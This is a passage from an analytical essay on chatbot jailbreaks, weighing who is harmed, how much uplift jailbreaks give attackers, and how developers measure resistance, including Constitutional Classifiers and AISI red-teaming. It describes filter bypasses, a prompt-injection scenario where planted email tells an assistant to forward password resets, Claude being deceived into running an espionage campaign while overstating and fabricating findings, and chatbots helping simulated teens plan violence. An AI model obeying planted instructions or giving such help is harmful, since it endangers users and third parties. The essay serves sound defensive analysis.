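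The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with similar suits, 13 in all (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The Raines don't appear to have a trial date, and no court is known to have decided whether their son's bypassing the protections would excuse OpenAI.

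Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

### Third parties

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group on the messaging service Telegram, whose members used tools including Microsoft's Designer image generator and shared tips for getting past its filters. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced images to the message board 4chan, where users treated getting past such filters as a game. The Verge reported that one post on X drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before the platform suspended the account. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for a few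 days. Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened them anyway.

The people who made the images knew what they were asking for, and there were probably not many of them, but neither fact helped Swift. Even if 1,000 people had taken part, that one post would have had 45,000 views for each of them. Some people will have looked more than once, but the makers were plainly a tiny fraction of the audience. Once the images were out, anyone could copy them, and Microsoft's new filters couldn't remove them. Swift at least had fans who reported the posts and a platform that acted within a day, neither of which a schoolgirl can count on if her classmates make such a picture of her.

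A user's motive is a poor guide to who gets hurt. Much ordinary jailbreaking is about sex or fun, which sounds harmless, but the 4chan users were apparently having fun too. A user who writes a sexual story about an invented character may hurt nobody, but he does serious harm if he makes a sexual picture of a real woman. In the Grok episode, the same harm happened on a far larger scale, mostly without jailbreaks.

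Two of the essay's three authors later made an exception for one harm of this kind. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model usually can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. A fraudster's email can look like any other email with a deadline and a link, so a model that refused to write it would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model. But sexual material showing children is wrong however it is used, so they think it is important to train models to refuse to make it.

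Narayanan and Kapoor first gave intimate images made without the subject's consent as another example, but withdrew it after a reader objected. A model doesn't know whether the person in the picture consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that is worthwhile, and many developers do it. Some users can't get harmless nudes as a result, but that is a much smaller loss than if the model refused to write emails.

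Narayanan and Kapoor don't spell out what this means for jailbreaks, but it seems to follow that resistance matters for these images. If it matters that a model refuses to make an image, it also matters how easily a user can get around the refusal. Even one sexual image of a child does harm, so resisting jailbreaks is worth the effort even if few users attempt them.

Third parties can suffer from text as well. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI says that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, but it can hardly say the same of the shooting victims.

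### The public at large

A cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon may harm thousands of people whom the attacker has never heard of. None of them has consented, and most won't know that a chatbot was involved. The expected harm can be large even if there are few attackers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that only ten people in the world try to get help with a weapon, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and that a success would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, even though ten people are too few to show up in any survey of users.

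Narayanan and colleagues would accept the arithmetic but dispute that refusal training changes the odds, and they advise against relying on it for catastrophic risks unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor add that would-be bioterrorists can already learn from the internet how to create pathogens. The hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions about those steps are about biology in general, so the only way to guarantee that a model never helps is to have it refuse all bioengineering questions. These objections are serious, but they concern how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and how many scientists a refusal would hinder, so whether they are sound doesn't depend on the number of attackers.

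Anthropic's rules on hacking depend on the possible damage. It prohibits some tasks, such as helping someone avoid detection or move stolen data out of a network, because they could do great harm and are common in real attacks, even though defenders regularly do the same things. It classes others, such as developing an exploit (a way to take advantage of a software flaw), as high-risk dual use.

Governments can also react strongly to a single jailbreak when they think the public is at risk. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it considered narrow, and it disabled both models for all customers to comply. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, said that Fable had been repairing insecure code,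 which is what defenders need it to do. Willison, who quotes her, agreed. The two sides disagreed about whether what the jailbreak unlocked was dangerous, not about how many people had used it.

### When the user is the target

Prompt injection, in which an outsider plants the instructions, doesn't fit the view at all. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, imagines an assistant called Marvin that manages his email. A stranger emails Marvin instructions to find password-reset messages, forward them to the stranger, and delete the evidence. In a real test, the security company Invariant Labs left instructions on a public page of the software site GitHub. An AI assistant that read the instructions published details from the project owner's private files, including his plans to move to South America.

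Willison calls stopping 99% of such attacks a failing grade, because attackers keep trying until something works. They can also send the same email to a million people. Narayanan and colleagues agree that this case is different. For chatbots that can access personal data, they accept the comparison with software security and consider it extremely dubious to rely mainly on the model's training.

| Who suffers the harm | Did they consent? | Does the small number of attackers lower the stakes? |
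|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users who meet offensive output unasked | No | The number is irrelevant, since nobody is attacking |
| Competent adults who get round a refusal at their own risk | Largely, if they understand the danger | Yes |
| Children and people in crisis who get round a refusal | No | It lowers the total, but not the harm to each of them, which can be fatal |
| Third parties, such as people in fabricated sexual images | No | Very little, because one user can harm many people and others can spread the result |
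| The public at large | No | Very little, because a single success could harm thousands |
| Users whose assistant reads planted text | No | No, because one attacker can target any number of users |

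## Estimating what a successful jailbreak gives the attacker

A jailbreak adds to the harm in the world only if it lets the attacker do something he couldn't have done otherwise, or do it faster or more often. Someone who spends an hour getting a chatbot to reveal what is already in a chemistry textbook has gained very little. A developer deciding how much resistance to build therefore has to estimate uplift, which is a difference:

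uplift = what the attacker can do with the jailbroken chatbot − what the same attacker can do without it

The baseline is what the attacker can do without the jailbroken chatbot, using resources such as search engines, textbooks, instructional videos, weaker chatbots that answer without a jailbreak, and open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

The usual mistake is to count every forbidden answer as harm, even though the answer may be wrong, too vague to use, or available elsewhere. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation scored both whether the model answered and how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may respond without providing anything useful.

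An estimate takes five steps.

1. Choose a specific attacker and goal. A teenager and an intelligence service start with very different skills.
2. List what the attacker must do between getting an answer and causing harm. Some of these tasks, such as obtaining materials, may defeat a person who has perfect instructions.
3. Estimate how likely the attacker is to succeed, and how long it would take, with the best alternative he could realistically use.
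4. Make the same estimate with the jailbroken chatbot, allowing for its mistakes.
5. Subtract, then multiply the difference by the number of such attackers and the damage each success would do.

Suppose 100 people jailbreak a chatbot for help with the same crime, and all of them get an answer. If five would have succeeded with other tools and seven succeed with the chatbot, the jailbreaks led to two extra crimes. Counting all 100 forbidden answers or all seven crimes would overstate the harm.

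A chatbot can give an attacker uplift even when the facts are public, because it can save weeks of reading, find the error in a failed attempt, or do the work itself.

The baseline also changes over time. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same subtraction to the release of new models and call the result marginal risk. By 2024, they and a larger group of collaborators had found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in fake intimate images. The finding on software flaws is now out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases. Each cost about $1,000. Attackers can now get that kind of help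 without jailbreaking a closed chatbot.

### The argument that attackers have easier routes

Some researchers think this is already true of most misuse. In *Jailbreaking*, an article from the Belgian university KU Leuven, Van hamme writes that companies don't care about jailbreaking and that he can't entirely disagree. He argues that attackers choose the easiest method. Someone who jailbreaks a closed chatbot has to keep finding new ways past it as the developer improves its defences, whereas an open-weight model's refusals only have to be removed once, and copies without them are available to download. He adds that a successful jailbreak reveals little that people can't find through search engines, textbooks or online communities, so its practical impact is modest.

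Van hamme expects this to change as models become more capable and people let them act with less supervision. His most recent source is from 2024, and for hacking the change seems to have begun since then. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that October, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment AI's cyber risks started to materialise.

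Serious attackers don't always take the easiest route, since some use closed chatbots. The state-sponsored hackers of 2025 used Claude, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a disclosure in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases can't show how common this choice is, because Anthropic can see how people use Claude but nobody can see how someone uses an open-weight model on a private computer. Known cases will therefore be skewed towards closed models, whatever attackers prefer.

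The path-of-least-resistance argument fails where the guarded model is much more capable than the alternatives. CAISI tested how far models could get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, scored 21.4%. The closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both sold to the public, scored 38.1% and 40.7%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, scored 57.2%. CAISI ran the closed models without the safeguards that surround them, so their scores roughly indicate what a thorough jailbreak would have unlocked. An attacker who settled for GLM-5.2 would have given up about half of what the public closed models could do on this test. The argument still holds for someone who wanted a batch of insults, because GLM-5.2 would have served him just as well.

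### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the time between them. Raschka (2026) made the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculating on 3 December that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

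The gap in hacking seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that estimate in October 2026 by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

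A November test suggests that the gap between an open-weight model and one the public can't use can look small. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate networks and had models try to break in. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites WIRED, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21.

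Price won't deter attackers from using open-weight models either. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's testing.

If these gaps persist, strong resistance to jailbreaks would delay attackers' access to a given capability by between three and seven months. An ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 would reach open-weight models between March and July 2027, and from then on a determined attacker would gain little by jailbreaking the closed one. Because these averages hide large differences between skills, the developer should test whether an open-weight model can do the task rather than rely on the date. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps in hacking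 ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026, and that the results don't extend to other fields such as biology.

Models can also improve a lot in a few months. The four-month gap that Epoch AI measured corresponded to about eight points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. AISI calls it preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools. But software makers can issue a fix faster than their customers can install it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change tactics in a week. Protection against a new disease may take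 even longer, so a four-month delay would achieve less there.

As models gain new capabilities, the developer has to keep moving its strongest safeguards to those that open-weight models still lack. It can relax some older safeguards, which still block legitimate requests but now give less protection. It shouldn't drop them all, because casual wrongdoers rarely switch to an open-weight model.

### What a jailbreak does to the answers

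A jailbroken model may also be less capable than it was before. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure the loss. Few people can judge whether instructions for a bomb would work, so they used questions with known answers, namely multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and maths problems from primary school to competition level. They made models refuse these questions, got round the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were still right. They defined the loss as a proportion of the original accuracy:

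jailbreak tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy of the original model

The accuracy when jailbroken includes only the questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak that often fails doesn't raise the tax.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, originally solved about 94% of the primary-school problems. The most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91% on them, which implies that the model got only about 8% right. The largest tax in the study was 92%. But some jailbreaks had almost no tax, and how often a method got past the refusal didn't predict how much it damaged the answers. The tax wasn't smaller for larger models, and it wasn't consistently larger for harder problems.

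Nikolić and colleagues had trained or instructed models to refuse maths, but these might behave differently from a commercial chatbot, so they also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its existing safeguards. They reworded simple sums to mention things like bombs, which made Claude refuse most of them. To check that odd wording wasn't causing wrong answers, they also wrote versions about unicorns and kept only the questions that Claude could solve in that form. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

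The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, gives a developer some protection against people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A novice who follows a wrong instruction in a laboratory may lose weeks before noticing. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, then switch to a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less. Nikolić and colleagues also found that retraining a model to stop refusing preserved most of its accuracy. Anyone with an open-weight model can do this, so a less accurate answer from a closed chatbot adds less to what an attacker could already get.

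There is less evidence on later models. In 2026, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and picked the most effective. The answers it got this way often contained less relevant detail than answers without a jailbreak, in both hacking and biology. That is consistent with jailbreaks still making answers worse, but CAISI measured detail, not accuracy, and a model that partly refuses will also give less detail. GAO's investigators got usable information out of four leading chatbots that same year, so a developer can't count on this loss of quality to stop a skilled attacker.

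### Trials with novices in biology

The best way to measure uplift is to give similar people the same task, with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who spent up to eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked alone on five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

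On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. People with AI asked for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate as the other group, because the chatbots often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and ingredients. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in AI, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

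AI may still have helped, despite this null result. Nearly 69% of the AI group managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter. If an attack had an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, making it 1.4 times as likely would add 400 expected deaths.

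Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. That is a little more than a threefold rise; the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Experts took four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

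The two groups of participants used largely the same generation of chatbots, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results probably reflects the tasks. A chatbot can answer a hard question about virology, but it can't do the laboratory work, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The laboratory trial is a better guide to physical misuse, but Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

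One exception in the computer-based study shows that the benefit of AI depends on what people already have. For a task about designing a virus, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method. People with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper replaced the help AI usually gives, though some refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected this test.

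They also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence about jailbreak resistance than it sounds, because participants who never met a refusal would also have had no difficulty to report. The figure also comes from what people wrote about their experience, not from a count of blocked requests.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. Earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants, so one or two unusually able people could change the result.

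None of this directly measures the uplift from a jailbreak. The comparison groups had the internet but no AI, whereas a real attacker who fails to jailbreak a closed chatbot can turn to an open-weight one. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above o3 at 147.3 and Claude Opus 4 at 143.4, though the margins of error overlap. The index covers general ability, not biology in particular, but it suggests that much of the help these novices got in 2025 is now available without a jailbreak. A developer could learn much more about how much protection its safeguards add from a trial that gave one group a leading model without safeguards and the other an open-weight model.

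### The 2025 espionage campaign

The hackers who used Claude in 2025 were experts with plenty of resources, so their case shows a different kind of uplift. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they deceived Claude about the work's purpose and had it attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful" of the roughly 30 targets.

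Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, far faster than a person could.

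Claude's mistakes also slowed the hackers down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools that security testers also use, and their own software mainly connected those tools to Claude. A well-funded state group could have run the same tools without AI, so the jailbreak mainly saved them labour. If Claude did 80–90% of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. The true figure is probably lower, because the hackers had to check Claude's output and some of its work was useless.

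There are good reasons to doubt parts of this account. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, and it published no list of technical traces that outside investigators could use to confirm the campaign or who was behind it. Its estimate of Claude's share of the work comes from the speed, number and pattern of requests, which are strong evidence of automation but weaker evidence that the work was valuable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that defenders need AI like Claude. The case doesn't support its suggestion that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale, because this group was experienced and well funded.

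Even if the account is right, a jailbreak of the Claude models available in September 2025 would be much less useful to the same group now. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2. AISI found that it could get as far through a simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. Better resistance in 2025 might therefore have denied the hackers this help for about nine months. Whether that delay would have justified the effort depends on what the targets would have done with the time.

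## Measuring how much resistance defences provide

We know that the hackers who used Claude in 2025 got past its safeguards, but not whether it took them ten minutes or a month. A safeguard that delays an attacker by a month may be worth having even if it eventually fails, so developers need a way to measure that delay.

The easiest way to measure resistance is to send a chatbot a fixed set of test prompts and count the share that produce harmful output. A developer can repeat this test with every new version. It can also give skilled testers a forbidden goal and record how many hours they need for a first success. Finally, it can check whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal, and whether the answers are as good as an unguarded model's.

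### How a chatbot can score 99% and fail in minutes

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot with 1,000 fixed jailbreak prompts, and the chatbot resists 99% of them. The ten that work are all versions of one jailbreak that has circulated online for months and works for any request. An expert who starts with the well-known jailbreaks will find it within minutes, and can then use it for everything else he wants. The chatbot does very well on the first measure but very badly on the other two.

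A 99% score can also mislead when no single jailbreak works reliably. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 300 has a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will have a better chance than this, while one who keeps repeating a request that the chatbot always refuses will never succeed.

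OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test. The first measures how many of a fixed set of adversarial prompts the model refuses. In the second, the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. OpenAI found that Astra improved on earlier models in both.

The fixed test probably exaggerates the improvement. Attacker programs generated its prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from a program that was not used in Astra's training. Both tests also left out the classifiers used alongside the model in the public product, so they measured only one layer of the defence.

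OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but an attacker who can try a dozen times may still succeed.

### Plain requests

Some chatbots don't resist at all in certain areas, so the first test is how they respond to a direct request. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran this test in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Their researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys, signalled an interest in violence, and asked ten popular chatbots for help in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and knife attacks.

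Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the ten chatbots tested helped about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in only 12% of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, with Meta AI helping in 97% and Perplexity in all of them. DeepSeek wrote "Happy (and safe) shooting!" at the end of a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle.

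Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. If every chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine did so about 5% of the time on average. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused to help.

Much of this help probably gave users little they couldn't find elsewhere, since people on hunting forums also recommend rifles. But those people usually aren't replying to a 13-year-old who sounds interested in shooting people, as the chatbots were. The test shows whether a chatbot takes account of what a user has told it, and most did not.

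The Center is a campaign group that chose the scenarios itself, and the results describe chatbots as they were in late 2025. Even so, a developer whose chatbot helps in 97% of these cases has no reason to spend money on jailbreak resistance in this area yet, because users don't need a jailbreak to get help.

Gaps like this can also exist in a category that a developer has otherwise defended. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that systems sometimes answered harmful requests in such a category without a jailbreak.

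### Casual attempts

A casual jailbreaker will spend a few minutes on an attempt and then give up. Cisco's July 2026 tests are a reasonable guide to what such a person can achieve. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. No model was fully resistant. The highest success rate was 88%, so that figure doesn't describe the most resistant chatbot.

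This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that a well-defended system can resist experts in the same field for hours. The most likely explanation is that the two define success differently. "Information about biological weapons" could cover anything from the history of anthrax to a working method, while AISI looks for a universal jailbreak that gives answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's. The same chatbot could easily fail the first test in five turns but withstand the second for a day.

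We can't tell how much uplift the 88% represents without knowing what the answers contained. Five turns is alarmingly few if those answers would have helped someone in a laboratory.

### Experts with hours to spend

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested.

The time this took varied widely. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, that it had tested for biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

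This comparison doesn't establish a general trend, since it covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, shows that resistance varies by type of harm and by developer. Testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harms. They needed about 30 minutes to break one developer's latest model and about five hours to break another's.

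AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. For example, a developer may build a classifier that recognises only biological misuse, which does not stop fraud. Areas with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because a developer can block more without obstructing ordinary users.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands something that a weaker classifier monitoring it does not. Developers therefore have to test the resistance of each new model.

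AISI's most recent detailed results concern GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

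OpenAI let AISI's testers see the exact wording of the rules, the reasoning of the system that enforced them, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Without this help, which real attackers lack, the testers would presumably have taken longer. But real attackers far outnumber AISI's testers and can keep trying for months after the launch.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show why closing known jailbreaks isn't enough. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

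That last figure of zero doesn't show that GPT-5.6 was secure, because it applies to one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about, and AISI kept finding others. Attackers may also come to need fewer skilled people to find jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

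AISI credits part of the progress in biology to extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers that learn from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps.

1. Staff write a "constitution", which lists kinds of content that the chatbot may and may not produce. For example, it may explain how to make mustard but not mustard gas.
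2. A language model turns each rule into a large number of example requests and answers, some harmless and some harmful.
3. Further programs rewrite the examples in many styles, including those of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content however someone presents it.
4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other reads the answer while the chatbot is writing it, and can stop it partway through.

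The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained only on questions about mustard gas might block anything about mustard. The method is also quick to update, because when a new danger appears, staff can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real users to supply them.

Anthropic first tested a prototype defence by offering outside testers up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that would get a guarded version of Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run for Anthropic to offer it to the public.

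The company then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the system needed 23.7% more computing power.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of this system online for a week and challenged the public to break it. About 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

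Someone could truthfully say that the classifiers stopped everyone for 3,000 hours, that they blocked more than 95% of attacks, or that the public broke them in a week, although the first claim describes a stricter system than the other two. The public challenge is the best guide to what determined people could do to a system that Anthropic might have used. It suggests that someone could find a universal jailbreak after a few thousand hours of collective effort, far more than the ten minutes AISI needed for its easiest model.

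Anthropic described a successor in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026). The first version checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. The new one checks the whole exchange. On its own, this change would have required more compute, so Anthropic added a first check that needs little compute. It screens every exchange using signals from inside the main model and sends only the suspicious ones to the stronger classifier.

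The new system adds about 1% to the computing required and refuses about 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of testing, people found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. If these results also apply in everyday use, they weaken the claim that strong resistance must require a lot of extra computing or annoy users, at least for a narrow subject such as chemical and biological weapons.

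Hacking is harder to guard against. OpenAI uses a similar system for GPT-5.6, in which a fast first check is followed by a slower model that decides whether to block. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases.

### What Fable 5's launch tests established

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry. It offered rewards to outsiders who could break the classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of this testing produced no universal jailbreak. Outside specialists hadn't found one for long hacking tasks either, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first session.

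Another outside tester sent Fable 5 individual requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. That rules out the easiest attacks, but the test has the same weaknesses as any other fixed test.

Even if these testers would find a universal jailbreak once every 330 hours on average, there would be about a 5% chance that they found none in 1,000 hours. The result is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break than a system that was broken in seven hours, but we can't conclude that it would withstand 10,000 hours of testing. A hundred equally skilled people would put in 1,000 hours in less than two working days.

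The result also depends on what counts as a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined it as any method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak that falls well short of this can still cause trouble. The US government restricted the model the same month over one that Anthropic considered narrow.

Some of Fable 5's resistance also came from a wide safety margin. It passed most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, which frustrated people with legitimate questions. A developer that copied the classifiers but let its main model answer more of these questions shouldn't expect the same test results.

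Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

### Why developers settle for partial resistance

*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the US policy group ARI, explains why perfect resistance is hard to achieve. An AI model learns approximate boundaries from examples. A model that tells cats from dogs might learn that cats have pointier ears, and will then misjudge some pointy-eared dogs. A chatbot learns which requests to answer and which to refuse in much the same way. It will misjudge some requests, and an attacker can look for those.

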